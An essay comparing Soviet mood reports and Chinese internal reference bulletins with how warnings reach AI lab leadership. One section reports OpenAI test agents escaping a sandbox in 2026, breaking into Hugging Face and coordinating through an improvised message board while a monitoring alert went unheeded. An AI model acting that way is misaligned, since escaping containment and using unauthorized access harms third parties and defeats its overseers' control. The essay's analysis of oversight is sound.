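# Internal intelligence bulletins and how bad news reaches AI lab leadership

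## What internal bulletins are and what they can teach an AI lab

An internal bulletin is a regular report, restricted to a few readers, that gives leaders information the press and routine paperwork leave out. Communist governments built very large bulletin systems in the twentieth century. Companies have a looser version in the rules and habits staff follow when reporting risks to executives. Both exist because the person at the top of a large organization sees very little first hand and relies on other people to report on things like bread queues or server logs. Those people decide what to write down, and their careers usually depend in part on the person they write for.

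Such a system can fail for reasons other than fear. In October 1915, during the First World War, the Russian interior minister ordered provincial officials to report every month on the population's mood and gave them a standard list of questions. *Information Is the Alpha and Omega of Our Work* (Holquist, 1997) recounts that the officials called the mood satisfactory and then reported no change month after month until the revolution of February 1917. The ministry seems to have learned next to nothing from these reports. Holquist attributes the officials' answers to inexperience, since the state had rarely asked them about such things before.

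### Svodki, neican and escalation

A *svodka* (plural *svodki*) was a Soviet summary report. The ones relevant here described popular mood, and the secret police or the party compiled them from sources such as intercepted letters and overheard conversations. In 1920, during the civil war, the Soviet government had about ten thousand officials reading nearly all mail and copying out extracts for the summaries. In 1913, by Holquist's count, the whole Russian Empire had employed forty-nine people to open mail, mostly that of suspected revolutionaries and diplomats.

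*Neican* are Chinese "internal reference" reports. Journalists write them for officials instead of the public, and the state classifies them by how many people may read them. Martin Dimitrov, a political scientist at Tulane University, told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2023) that the three main collectors of information in any communist regime are the party, state security and the news agency. Dimitrov also reads the margins of such documents, where leaders wrote their reactions. In China, a leader's handwritten comment is called a *pishi* (written instruction) and can order action. Neican are probably closer than the svodki to what an AI company would want, because a reporter comes from outside the office whose failures the report describes.

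Corporate escalation means passing a concern to someone with more authority, either because a rule requires it or because somebody chooses to. It moves one concern at a time, whereas a bulletin goes out on schedule whether or not anyone is alarmed. Escalation by rule also needs a threshold set in advance. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) compared AI companies' safety policies with established risk management and listed what earlier reviews had found missing from the policies: a well-defined risk tolerance, quantitative or even semi-quantitative assessment, and a systematic search for risks. Without a threshold, nobody has a duty to escalate, so a concern moves up only if someone chooses to raise it. Each manager who receives it can then drop or soften it, which is called filtering.

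### Information people give and information rulers take

Dimitrov starts from the dictator's dilemma: rulers who are feared hear less of the truth about the dangers they face. *Is There Really a Dictator's Dilemma?*, by Gehlbach, Luo and colleagues, has since modelled the problem formally. If the dilemma had no solution, dictatorships should fall often. But single-party communist regimes outlast every other kind of dictatorship, and Dimitrov wanted to know how. *Dictatorship and Information* (2023) compares communist Bulgaria with China, and its answer depends on a distinction between two ways of finding out what people think.

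Involuntary collection means the state takes information through informers, opened letters and cameras. Any determined regime can do this. But people often suspect someone is watching and say in public that they support what they privately oppose, which political scientists call preference falsification. Regime insiders knew about it. One Bulgarian polling center's surveys showed 90 to 92 percent agreement with official policy. A former employee told Dimitrov that the staff had warned their superiors the figures could not be true, and that the superiors already knew. The interviewer brings up this exchange in CACR's *Martin K. Dimitrov on China's Regime Resilience in Comparative Perspective* (2023), a conversation with Dimitrov about the book.

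Voluntary provision is information that people choose to give, above all in letters of complaint. Someone who writes to the authorities about an unpaid pension wants the pension, and so has little reason to lie. One letter proves little, and complainants are far from a random sample. But when officials add up thousands of letters, they can see trends in complaints about housing or wages while each grievance is still private. Protests also reveal discontent, but only after it has become public and other people can join in. Dimitrov therefore thinks that a government needs voluntary provision to act before trouble starts, and that surveillance mostly measures discontent that has already shown itself.

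Complaints fell as the Eastern European regimes approached collapse, which Dimitrov did not expect before going into the archives. Insiders read the fall as a loss of trust, because people who expect no answer stop writing. One Bulgarian regional administrator, seeing very few complaints, reasoned that either the party had solved everyone's problems or nobody trusted it anymore. For the same reason, a ruler has a practical interest in protecting people who complain from retaliation, whatever the ruler thinks of it morally.

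A high number of complaints can hide a decline in everyday ones, though. Hannah Chapman's study of 1.7 million appeals to Russia's president between 2017 and 2023, which appears in Stanford FSI's *The Information Paradox*, found that urgent crises brought in appeals despite repression while everyday complaints declined. The channel Dimitrov praises also carried mostly complaints about jobs, housing and the like. People who complained about strictly political matters could expect to suffer for it, so the regimes learned least through this channel about whether people thought they should be in charge at all.

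### What counts as bad news at an AI lab

A frontier developer, or AI lab, is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta, that trains the most capable AI models. A chief executive runs the company (or, at Google and Meta, a much larger business of which AI is one part) with a small group of senior people who oversee research, products and security. A board of directors can normally replace the chief executive, but it meets only occasionally and gets most of its information from the executives it oversees. It is not always obvious which of these people should receive a given piece of news, and an accurate warning could be useless if it goes to the wrong one. *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI employees, the company's president, Greg Brockman, and its security chief, Dane Stuckey, made many of the daily decisions about security, and the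 chief executive, Sam Altman, was not deeply involved.

Some bad news concerns a safeguard that has failed. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws in a sandbox, a computing environment that is supposed to be sealed off from the internet. Models working as agents, meaning that they take many steps toward a goal without a person directing each one, got out and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The episode also revealed a dangerous capability, because the agents had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. OpenAI's technical report attributes most of the intrusion to a research model that the company never meant to release, so outsiders could not have learned what the model was capable of before the intrusion.

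Other bad news concerns people. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had found a recording device in an executive conference room. This security breach did not surprise several former employees. AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026) reports that staff had raised concerns about the company's security practices since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Sometimes the bad news is only a doubt. Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives that nobody was properly monitoring the newest models during testing. The executives answered that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible to release the models on time, and the employees said that no extra precautions followed. The New York Times broke that story, which also ran as Business Standard's *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't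 doing enough about security* (2026). According to 杨, an OpenAI spokesman replied that the company takes every safety concern seriously and has dedicated internal channels for reporting them.

Dimitrov's distinction between involuntary collection and voluntary provision of information fits AI labs well. A lab collects information involuntarily when it monitors its models, and an engineer provides it voluntarily by sending a worried email. An incident signal is any observation, by a person or an automated check, that a model or safeguard may have failed. Automated checks have no promotion at stake, which seems to be an advantage over informers, but somebody still has to work out what the signal means. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reports that on June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity. Responders traced it to agents that were using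 an improvised message board to move through the network, and on-call staff decided that the test could continue. Dimitrov makes a similar point about China, which still relies on great numbers of human informants despite its cameras, because footage alone rarely shows what a person intends.

### Whether the comparison is fair

One obvious and good objection is that a secret police force is a terrible model for anything. Holquist gives this objection a sharper form than the moral one, arguing that historians go wrong when they treat the svodki as a primitive opinion poll. On this reading, the Soviet state reported on people's thoughts as part of its effort to remake them, not to adjust its policies to their moods. Holquist cites the labor camps, where by one official report the network of informants took in nearly 8 percent of prisoners by 1944. The state had already labeled these people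 hostile and locked them up, so it can hardly have been looking for hidden enemies among them. This evidence is not conclusive, since any prison governor has reasons to want informers, but Holquist also cites an estimate that in the 1920s the police sent extracts from 70 to 90 percent of the letters they examined to other agencies for action.

If Holquist is right, a svodka that misjudged public opinion may still have done what its makers wanted, so it would be a mistake to treat it as a failed safety report. Talgatova (2026) writes in *Information Control in Autocracies* that researchers now treat surveillance, censorship, propaganda and repression as one integrated system. A lab that copies only the reporting cannot assume it will work as it did within that system.

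Dimitrov's officials wanted to know what people were unhappy about, which seems to contradict Holquist. Much of the difference comes from the periods and countries they study. Holquist writes mainly about Russia from the First World War through the early Soviet decades. Dimitrov chose Bulgaria and China partly because repression declined in both over time, which made it possible for people to volunteer information. These later regimes had more use for honest complaints, so their experience is a better guide for a company.

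Staff are also in a very different position. An engineer at an AI lab can quit, sue or call a reporter, while a Soviet official who tried the equivalent risked far more than a job. Lab employees do speak out. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, describes a public statement in which some 1,337 employees, including senior staff from all the major Western labs, asked the US government to help pace AI progress. A California law, SB 53, also requires large frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risk, including risk from models they use only internally.

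One can study how a report travels without admiring the people who ordered it, and this is narrower and more useful than likening AI labs to dictatorships. Holquist's comparisons include Vichy France, which opened more than 2.4 million letters in December 1943 alone through a service that the democratic Third Republic had set up, and Britain, which had its "mass observation" project. Holquist concludes that states of every type shared these techniques but differed in how they used them and to what end.

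Two features of internal bulletins carry over to an AI lab. The first is the closed circle of readers. In both settings only a handful of people see the full picture, so nobody else can correct a mistake they share. Rulers also had a reason to keep the circle small that executives may recognize, which is that informed insiders could move against them. Matovski (2024), in *Martin K. Dimitrov. Dictatorship and Information*, notes that the plotters who removed Bulgaria's leader, Todor Zhivkov, found the courage to act only after reading security reports on popular discontent. The second feature is that the writer depends on the reader's favor. A lab manager who reports that a model is unsafe to release is often reporting to the person who set the release date. The stakes are lower than in Sofia or Beijing, but concern about pay and promotion is enough to make people choose their words carefully.

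Secrecy is the most worrying feature of internal bulletins because it removes the outside checks that would expose a bad report. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* describes how a developer can control which risk research happens, who sees the results, how credible they appear, and whether the company acknowledges them. Some secrecy is justified, since publishing the details of a monitoring system would help people evade it. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) warns that pressure to publish could also discourage companies from examining themselves closely, for fear of having to disclose what they find.

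The freedom to leave and to talk is the best reason to reject the comparison, but it helps the leader less than it seems to. An engineer who resigns in protest may warn the public, but the company loses someone who could see the problem. Dimitrov found that complaints and protests are substitutes, so people who give up on one turn to the other. The two OpenAI employees wrote to their executives before their emails reached a newspaper. This is only one case, but Dimitrov's account would predict that order of events. The case also suggests that if a lab borrowed the involuntary half of the old systems and searched staff messages for signs of disloyalty, the complaints would stop and the discontent would go elsewhere.

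### From observation to response

Bad news takes the same path in a ministry and in a lab. Somebody observes something, and somebody compiles it with other observations into a report that a busy person can read. The report then goes up through managers, who may filter it, or through a bypass channel, which reaches leaders or overseers without going through the reporter's own managers. Finally, the leader may or may not read the report before responding.

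Where a warning stops on this path affects whether better compilation can help. A warning can be lost before it reaches anyone able to act on it, or overruled by a decision-maker who chooses not to act. OpenAI's technical report describes something close to a lost warning. An internal team had noticed agents using the message board in late May, but in early July the significance of those messages was still "not apparent to leaders" responsible for detecting and responding to incidents. The two employees' emails were overruled. Better compilation might have helped with the message-board sightings, but not with the emails, which the executives had already read and answered.

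Even a leader who wants to act may be unable to. Zhivkov knew about the discontent in Bulgaria and the plot against him, but he still fell in 1989. Dimitrov argues that by then the economy could no longer pay for concessions, and that targeted repression could not work because too few people were afraid.

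## How Soviet mood reports were gathered, compiled and delivered

A Soviet mood report usually began with a remark that somebody overheard at work. Several offices then shortened the report, and each had its own reasons for keeping some remarks and dropping others. In the 1920s and 1930s, the Communist Party and the secret police each ran such a system. The secret police was called the Cheka during the civil war, the GPU or OGPU from 1922, the NKVD from 1934 and the KGB from 1954.

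### Informants, party cells and opened letters

Davies, in *Stalin, Propaganda and Soviet Society During the Great Terror*, describes how the party passed reports of popular opinion upward. In theory, every party organization in a factory or government department had an informant who told the district party secretary what co-workers were saying. Officials condensed these accounts into a report for the regional party secretaries and the head of the local NKVD. An Information Department handled communication between the regions and Moscow, and Stalin seems to have received digests of the national mood. In practice, the system was haphazard. It worked best in cities and had great difficulty collecting anything in the countryside, where the party was weak.

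The police covered more of the population, with agents among peasants and artists as well as factory workers. Their instructions from 1922 were to find out how each group in the population reacted to the New Economic Policy, a partial return to private trade, and whether people understood it. *Information Reports of District Departments of OGPU of the Ural Region* (Kilin, 2017) examines some 3,550 sheets of police reports from 1924, in which informants appear under code names such as Ulcer, Star and Broom.

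Police also practiced perlustration, the opening of private letters to find out what people think. Holquist distinguishes it from censorship, which aims to control what people write. After the civil war, this work passed from military postal boards to the information departments of the secret police, whose extracts from letters grew longer through the 1920s.

The reports could be very informative. In the winter of 1936–37 parts of the country came close to famine, but the newspapers never mentioned it. Davies quotes intercepted letters from people who joined the bread queue at six the evening before, bringing chairs and pillows, and still might not get a loaf. The police compiled digests of such letters for the party. An official who read them would have known far more about the shortage than anyone who relied on the press.

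### Inside a district office

In the Urals, local police officers wrote to a district office, which summarized their reports. The regional office then summarized the summaries from fourteen districts. Kilin compares this process to a sieve, since facts dropped out at each level and the report became more general. Kilin found no examples of compilers falsifying facts, so most of the loss probably came from what they left out.

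A district report was due every two weeks and ran from 8 to 20 pages. Little happened in a provincial district in that time, and a letter could take two weeks to reach the local center, so compilers padded their reports with everything from the trade treaty with Britain to masturbation in children's homes. How much detail they gave about a place often depended on whether its mail had arrived.

The office in Troitsk sent its report to nine addresses: the regional police, the regional and district party committees, the district government, four other police offices and a senior assistant to the regional prosecutor. Because the police offices read one another's reports, they could pick up each other's phrases. Sending the report to the prosecutor's assistant is more troubling, because a complaint the police had recorded as information could also start a criminal case.

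Kilin thinks the compilers probably worked from a common questionnaire. They sorted social groups into those for Soviet power, those against it and those in between, and they had a stock sentence describing a group's attitude to the government, the party and the Red Army as "in general good." When compilers sympathized with a complaint, such as one from workers who wanted the protective clothing their contract promised, they wrote "workers say" and gave no names. When someone sharply attacked the government, they gave the speaker's full name. Compilers almost never asked for anything. Kilin found one exception, in which the Troitsk office begged its superiors to keep a factory from shutting down.

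### A report from Kharkiv

In early 1929 Stalin had just defeated his rival Leon Trotsky, and the police were arresting people they took for Trotsky's supporters. In Kharkiv, then the capital of Soviet Ukraine, the secret police (GPU) collected what factory workers said about the arrests. Lviv Center's *Kharkiv workers on the arrests of Soviet oppositionists in 1929* is an English translation of the resulting top-secret report. The report groups remarks under two headings, positive reactions and negative reactions, and then by factory. It usually gives the speaker's name and job, followed by the remark in capital letters.

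The two headings did not fit everything people said. At one printing house, a typesetter declared that it was high time to deal with the oppositionists. A colleague, Takhtaulov, answered that the opposition was right and that telling the truth had always landed people in jail. The compiler filed the whole exchange under positive reactions and added that Takhtaulov enjoyed drinking. A weaver asked who else there was to arrest except the workers, and this also went under positive, though it sounds like sarcasm. So did a statement by a worker named Maslovich, who sounds more frightened than supportive. He regretted speaking at a meeting the day before, blamed poor Russian for any misunderstanding and came out against the opposition.

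The negative heading is just as mixed. Workers at a tile factory complained that they had never heard a Trotskyist speak and so could not judge what the fight was about. An electrician thought the opposition had a point about wages. A printing worker wanted the party to re-educate oppositionists instead of firing them. A leader hoping to win these people over could have learned something from each, but the form grouped them with an oppositionist who compared the government to Wrangel, a general on the losing side of the civil war.

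The compiler does not count anything. A reader of the report could not tell whether the electrician spoke for three people or for half the plant, and workers who kept quiet do not appear at all. A foundry worker named Zhatnikov told colleagues, "Now you must speak carefully, or you'll end up in the opposition," but planned to go on speaking regardless. The police have the remark because someone reported it to them and named Zhatnikov.

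### The same events through police and party eyes

On December 1, 1934, Leonid Nikolaev shot Sergei Kirov, the party leader in Leningrad. *Svodki and popular opinion in Stalinist Leningrad* (Rimmel, 1999) draws on hundreds of reports on how the city reacted. Police reports concentrated on hostile opinion because the police's job was to find enemies. Party officials included plenty of loyal remarks because discontent in a factory suggested that its party organization had failed, but they also took care to show that they were still alert to enemies. According to Davies, both the police and party officials insisted that critics were a minority.

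For three weeks the authorities did not reveal that Nikolaev had been a party member. Many people guessed it anyway, and propagandists classed this true statement as "unhealthy." The police treated it as a dangerous rumor and worried about how often it turned up. Party organizers heard the same talk but complained that they had nothing to answer it with. One at the Electro-Technical Institute asked what there was to say about the murder when the papers were silent. The organizers saw the problem as a shortage of facts, which was closer to the truth, but the leadership usually told them to improve "mass explanatory work."

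NKVD and party reports also differed over Grigory Zinoviev, a former party leader whom the regime blamed for inspiring the murder. The NKVD reported a history teacher who had mocked colleagues for once praising Zinoviev and now condemning him. It concluded that there were still too many "alien elements" among schoolteachers. Party instructors, who had to explain the same reversals to skeptical audiences, mostly reported that they were confused.

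Party compilers labeled a remark "healthy" if it agreed with that morning's newspaper, so the label was a poor guide to whether the speaker supported the regime. The newspapers had spent weeks demanding the harshest punishment for Zinoviev, but in January 1935 the court sentenced him to ten years in prison. Many workers objected that this was too lenient. The compilers labeled these objections "negative" and sent examples to the NKVD.

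A careful reader could compare the party and police reports, although they were not fully independent, since the party's regional reports also went to the NKVD. The NKVD could be very effective at getting what it wanted through its reports. In 1935 the Leningrad NKVD asked Kirov's successor, Andrei Zhdanov, for more control over people moving in and out of the city, and much of the request's wording reappeared in a regional party decree of May 17.

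### What compilation did to the news

By the mid-1930s the reports had a fixed form. Davies describes two to ten typed pages that always opened by stating that the majority had reacted in a "healthy" way. Loyal quotations followed, mostly repeating the newspapers. The next sentence began "However, alongside this there are certain cases of," followed by about three adjectives such as backward, unhealthy or anti-Soviet. Party officials nearly always described critical remarks as isolated, whether grumbling was rare or widespread, so the description was hardly more informative than the "no changes" that the tsar's officials had reported before 1917. One collective farmer whom Rimmel quotes estimated that for every ten people who cried over Kirov, a hundred were glad. He was probably exaggerating, but readers of the svodki had no way to check.

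Compilers also had reasons to make threats look bigger. As Kilin points out, a district police office had to show both that it knew its territory and that the territory was dangerous enough to justify the office. It might play a conflict down or up, depending on which mattered more that month. Davies thinks some informants may have added praise of Trotsky or a threat to kill Stalin to genuine complaints. Informants also listened hardest for whatever worried their superiors at the time. The police did punish invention, and in 1932 the authorities sentenced 180 informants to five years for supplying "unobjective information." This probably restrained few people in 1937, when the pressure to expose enemies was at its height.

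More informers did not necessarily mean better information. *Into and Beyond the Stalinist Model of Secret Policing* (David-Fox, 2023) summarizes research on Lithuania after the Second World War, where paperwork from a mass network of unreliable informers overwhelmed a badly understaffed secret police.

The worst feature of the system was that the people it quoted could be questioned or prosecuted for their remarks. "Anti-Soviet agitation" carried up to ten years in prison, and at the height of the terror prosecutors charged people over remarks as mild as saying that Greece had more fruit than the USSR. Rimmel found numerous reports of the NKVD taking people with "unhealthy" views away for questioning. In one case a young candidate for party membership, Fedorova, lost an argument about Trotsky with some older workers and then denounced them as an "anti-party" circle. They found out and promised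 to settle accounts with her. People who saw this happen would have learned to keep their opinions to themselves, so the police would have had less to report.

Some people still voiced criticism despite their fear. Davies compared reports from several archives and found that the critical views recorded during the terror did not differ much from those of earlier and later years. Fear did more to undermine the reports of loyal views, because nobody could tell whether a worker who expressed them was sincere or frightened.

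### How far historians trust the reports

Rimmel trusts the critical remarks more than the loyal ones because cursing Stalin was much riskier for a worker than repeating a slogan and brought no obvious gain. The critical remarks are also earthier and funnier. A cleaning woman at a chocolate factory, for example, said that the workers weeping over Kirov "just want to get promoted."

The weakness in this argument is that an informant could benefit from inventing a remark that was dangerous for the supposed speaker. Davies partly answers this objection by checking the reports against diaries, letters and émigré journals, which contain many of the same opinions. Neither historian thinks the svodki can show how common an opinion was, but Rimmel does see patterns in who held which views. Officials, students and party members made up about a third of the people whose critical remarks appear in the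 reports, but most of those who repeated the rumor that Nikolaev had killed Kirov out of jealousy over his wife.

Kaasik (2022), in *On the Attitudes of Residents of the Estonian SSR in State Security*, is much more skeptical, holding that "not a single Soviet era source is reliable." Kaasik writes about Estonia after Stalin, where mood reporting had become something like a ritual. Workers attended a compulsory meeting, an agitator introduced a topic, and speakers, some with prepared texts, approved of the party's wise policy. The party then passed their approval upward. Criticism was reduced to the phrase "there are also some shortcomings." At other times officials drew sweeping conclusions from a single incident because they needed an example for a campaign, and they filed all kinds of disobedience, real and invented, under "bourgeois nationalism." The reports still included a few plain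 questions, such as why no shop had rubber boots.

This disagreement arises partly because the historians read different documents. The Leningrad organizers of 1934 seem to have written in real distress, while the Estonian officials had decades of practice in writing what was expected of such reports. Kaasik also lacks the KGB's own mood reports on Estonia, which are in closed Russian archives. The surviving records are skewed elsewhere too. Rimmel suspects that Nikita Khrushchev, who ran the Moscow party in the later 1930s, had its most embarrassing files destroyed. David-Fox adds that the document collections published from the secret police archive in Moscow do not explain how their editors chose what to include.

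### Letters under Brezhnev

Under Leonid Brezhnev, who led the party from 1964 to 1982, the leadership paid more attention to letters, which people sent by choice. White (1983), in *Political Communications in the USSR*, dates the change to a party decree of August 1967 that required officials to analyze letters more often and normally deal with them within a month. The Central Committee, the party's governing body, received 352,500 letters in 1972 and 671,600 in 1980. Between 1971 and 1976, its staff sent 93 reviews of letters to the Politburo, the small group at the top of the party, and to the Secretariat. That is roughly one review for every 20,000 to 30,000 letters, so the letters were still heavily condensed.

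The newspapers received even more letters. At *Pravda*, the party's daily, a department of 70 people filled in a card for each letter with the writer's sex, apparent age and occupation and a short summary. Every month a computer broke the letters down by theme and region. This produced the kind of counts the svodki had lacked, although letter-writers were not a representative sample of the population. The paper also sent seven to ten thematic reviews a month to the authorities concerned.

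They also covered material that the public never saw. In Taganrog, 67 percent of the letters the local paper received were critical, compared with 8 percent of those it printed. An official who relied on the printed letters would have thought the city much more content than the full set suggested.

Sending a letter could still be risky. A carpenter named Dolgov reported that managers at an oil-processing factory were paying salaries to workers who did not exist. Investigators confirmed the charges, but by then the factory's party organization had expelled Dolgov as a troublemaker, and it took a national newspaper to put this right. Other writers abused the system. One man just out of prison sent more than 80 false accusations, which took 20 commissions to investigate. Like the complaints Dimitrov studied, most letters dealt with narrow problems. *Critical Letter Writing and Deliberation During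 the Brezhnev Era* (Buck, 2024) finds that officials used letters to monitor opinion but mostly answered very specific concerns that did not challenge the system.

### What the KGB told Gorbachev

The police line of reporting continued until the end. In February 1986 the head of the KGB, Viktor Chebrikov, sent Mikhail Gorbachev, the new party leader, a nine-page report on the previous year. In its opening, reproduced in Bukovsky Archive's *KGB report* (2016), Chebrikov described the KGB's work as "wholly subordinated" to fulfilling the party's demands. Many of the report's numbers measured the KGB's own successes. A rough translation, *Report of KGB of USSR for 1985*, lists 322 foreign "emissaries" refused entry and 25 nationalist groups "nipped in the bud." Such figures show how busy the police were, but they are a poor measure of discontent, since a rise could mean more nationalists or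 simply more arrests.

Vladimir Bukovsky, a dissident who copied many such documents, calls the yearly report an empty formality in Bukovsky Archive's *12. Reform?*, because the party leader heard about the measures as they happened. This is a fair reason not to read too much into one document. The Washington Times (2015) describes Raymond Garthoff's 2015 book on Soviet leaders and intelligence as a scathing indictment of what the intelligence services told their leaders, from the Stalin era to the end of the Cold War, and of what the leaders did with it, as when Stalin scrawled obscenities on warnings of the German invasion in 1941. The book is mainly about intelligence on the United States, so it is only indirect evidence about reporting on the Soviet public.

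On November 14, 1989, with coal miners on strike in the Arctic city of Vorkuta, Chebrikov's successor, Vladimir Kryuchkov, sent Gorbachev a two-page memorandum on the strike. According to the listing in Bukovsky Archive's *Threat to GDR Archives*, its subject was the influence of Andrei Sakharov, the physicist and dissident. Sakharov may well have had some influence on the miners, but the memorandum's focus resembles that of the Kharkiv report sixty years earlier, in which the police recorded what they overheard workers saying about the opposition and included a complaint about wages only in passing.

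## How Chinese internal reference reports travel from journalist to leader

In China, journalists gather much of the information that reaches officials, whereas in the Soviet Union the police and the party gathered most of it. A Chinese reporter who learns about a strike, a corrupt official or a deadly accident may not be able to print the story, but can still write it up for officials as neican (internal reference reports). *In Xi's China, even internal reports fall prey to censorship*, an October 2022 Associated Press investigation by Kang, points out that many other countries would consider this ordinary journalism.

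### Stories that are unfit for print

The Communist Party has separated internal from public publications since August 1927, when it told its public papers to rally the masses and its internal ones to explain policy and criticize the party's own mistakes. *论中国共产党的内参舆论监督思想* (Zhang 2015), a Chinese study of the official rules, traces what followed.

The reasons for keeping a story out of the newspapers changed over the years, but few concerned its accuracy. In 1956 Liu Shaoqi, one of Mao Zedong's most senior colleagues, told the state news agency, Xinhua, that an accurate report belonged in the internal bulletin if publishing it would help the enemy. Later guidelines added crimes nasty enough to cause panic and anything that would embarrass China abroad, such as prostitution and drug use. *Eyes Only* (Dimitrov, 2025) describes a leaked 2011 directive that restricted news of disasters, epidemics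 and unexpected incidents. Such news could be published only with the approval of the senior leader at the relevant level, who was often the person it would embarrass.

The same journalists write for the public and for officials, and editors decide where each piece goes. In January 1953 Xinhua told its branches to publish whatever they could and to explain why when they could not. Zhang still warns editors against switching to the internal bulletin as soon as a public story meets resistance. A journalist at a party newspaper in Beijing told the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese journalism, that the paper wrote internal reports only when editors or their party superiors had ruled out publishing a critical story. Editors may also send an internal report first and publish the story once the facts are clear.

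### What a reporter may write

In July 1953 the party's Central Committee issued a regulation on how Xinhua reporters should write internal reports. Reporters were to look for difficulties and mistakes in carrying out party policy, and for what people of different classes thought and complained about. They had to state when a problem began, how things stood, where the information came from and how reliable it was. They were not to draw conclusions, demand a remedy or take sides in local disputes. The 2011 directive similarly calls for plain, objective writing and reserves metaphors for the public press.

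The regulation also determined who saw a report before it reached Beijing. If the problem was at the prefecture level or below, the reporter sent the report straight to Xinhua's head office. If it was at the provincial level, the reporter had to show the text to the province's leaders first. They could object but not veto, and a reporter who still thought the central leadership should know had to send their objections along with the report. This review probably caught some errors. It also meant that reporters could use neican to bypass county officials but not provincial leaders, who learned what Beijing was about to hear and which reporter had written it.

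A bigger weakness is that provincial and city media produce internal reports for their own leaders. These reports can be useful on local matters. Kang mentions some that monitored air pollution in Hebei and guided the disposal of spoiled pickles in Hunan. But the China Media Project points out that provincial officials control the provincial broadcaster, so they can tone down or remove anything that might hurt them. From the late 1990s, commercial newspapers partly got around this problem by investigating officials in other provinces, who had no power over them. Xi Jinping, China's leader since 2012, has shown little interest in that kind of reporting.

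### Who reads which bulletin

Only a few outlets, mainly Xinhua, the *People's Daily* and China Central Television, regularly send reports to the national leadership. Xinhua sends the most, and by the early 2010s it had four levels of bulletin on domestic affairs.

| Bulletin | Readers | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Supplement to *Domestic Dynamics Proof* | The Politburo Standing Committee (the party's top handful of leaders) and officials directly concerned | The most serious and urgent matters |
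| *Domestic Dynamics Proof* | Heads of provinces and ministries, and their deputies | Important developments, sensitive problems and recommendations |
| *Internal Reference* | Officials at prefecture and department level | Less sensitive reports |
| *Internal Reference Selection* | County officials and their military equivalents | A weekly selection of the mildest items from the two bulletins above it |

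The secrecy markings run from "internal" through "confidential" and "secret" to "top secret." Because of this grading, a bulletin may discuss an official who is too junior to read it. *Internal Reference* now goes to lower-ranking readers than it did when Xinhua launched it in September 1949. Its readers then were members of the Central Committee and the top provincial leaders.

Dimitrov coded all 3,612 issues of *Internal Reference* published between 1949 and 1964, and found them full of reports of famine, shortages, theft and ethnic unrest. The most frequent items reported hostile opinions about the party. The *People's Daily* in those years mostly carried achievements and praise. The bulletins kept appearing even through the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution, though Zhang notes that political campaigns repeatedly disrupted their critical reporting.

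### The leader's written instruction

A leader who receives a report can ignore it, read it, or read it and write an instruction on it. According to China Media Project's *Written Comments*, a written instruction expresses the leader's attitude, may approve a course of action, and can name the office that should handle the matter, which then takes priority over other business. Dimitrov writes that a report with a written instruction on it automatically becomes a policy document. Private secretaries therefore work hard to get the right papers in front of the right leader.

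A written instruction can come within days. On January 30, 1953, *Internal Reference* carried an item on serious lawbreaking by village-level officials in Hebei. On February 2, Mao wrote to Xinhua, telling it to send the item to party committees across the country and to have its other branches collect similar news. Zhang does not say what happened to the Hebei officials, but Kang reports that neican have brought down officials and prompted campaigns against poverty and waste.

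The fullest chain from report to outcome began with an economic proposal. Wang Shaoguang's *Formation & functioning of internal reference in six cases* describes a report that Wang Jian, a researcher at the state planning commission's economic institute, sent through Xinhua in 1987. He proposed that China's coastal regions import materials on a large scale, process them and export the products. In January 1988 Deng Xiaoping, then China's most powerful leader, called for coastal regions to open up boldly and without delay. The Politburo approved the strategy on February 6, and the State Council (China's cabinet) held a conference about it on March 4. On March 18 the State Council issued a circular that extended the coastal open zones to 140 more cities and counties, bringing the zones' total population to 160 million. Wang Jian became one of "China's Top Ten Outstanding Youths of 1988."

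The case shows how fast a report could move once a leader liked it. It is much weaker evidence about how bad news travels, because Wang Jian was offering a plan for growth to leaders who wanted growth. All six of Wang Shaoguang's cases are successes, so they cannot show how many reports had no effect. Wang Shaoguang also co-wrote the report in one of them.

### What writers gain and risk

Academics in China told Dimitrov in 2023 and 2024 that an internal report can earn a bigger bonus and a faster promotion than an article in an open journal. Some universities and think tanks count a written instruction from a provincial leader or above as equal to a paper in a leading journal. Former mainland journalists told American researchers in the 1990s that editors gave internal assignments to their most senior or capable reporters, who liked being able to include unwelcome details.

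A bonus that depends on a leader's response gives writers a strong reason to choose subjects the leader wants to hear about. Their reports may still be accurate, but a writer can report carefully on rural roads for years and never examine a policy the leader has personally announced. The 1953 regulation required reporters to describe problems without proposing remedies, but a researcher who wants the leader to issue a written instruction has good reason to propose something the leader can approve.

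Reporters whose reports reach Beijing also have power over local officials' careers. Alfred Wu, a former reporter who met Xi when he governed Fujian province, told Kang that Xi always socialized with journalists from Xinhua and the *People's Daily*. Officials in Shanxi instead gave reporters cash and gold ingots to cover up a mine accident that killed 38 people. A reporter offered such bribes could make more by staying silent than from any bonus.

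Some people have used violence against journalists who write internal reports. In early 2018 two journalists from the internal reference team at Hebei's provincial television station investigated pollution in Quzhou County by a business that had registered as a goat-breeding cooperative but was making industrial plastic sprays. A mob beat them, stole their equipment and phones, tied one of them up and threatened to throw them down a well. A commentary in *The Beijing News* protested that the journalists had been attacked even though they were on a mission for the provincial party committee.

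### What changed under Xi

Kang interviewed a dozen Chinese academics, businesspeople and state journalists, most of them unnamed. They said that the internal reports were becoming less frank because contradicting the party line had become risky even in secret. The clearest case is that of a Xinhua journalist whose internal reports had helped bring down a senior executive at a state company. A close associate said that Xinhua used to be powerful enough to protect him, but "now, they say he can't report these things anymore."

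The party also discouraged criticism through formal rules, adding a ban on "improper discussion" of central policies to its disciplinary regulations in late 2015. A few months later Xi told the main party media that critical reporting and positive propaganda were the same thing. Kang does credit the anti-corruption campaign with reining in the corruption that had made the old system easy to manipulate. But the campaign also jailed Xi's rivals, and reporters grew more careful about what they put in internal memos.

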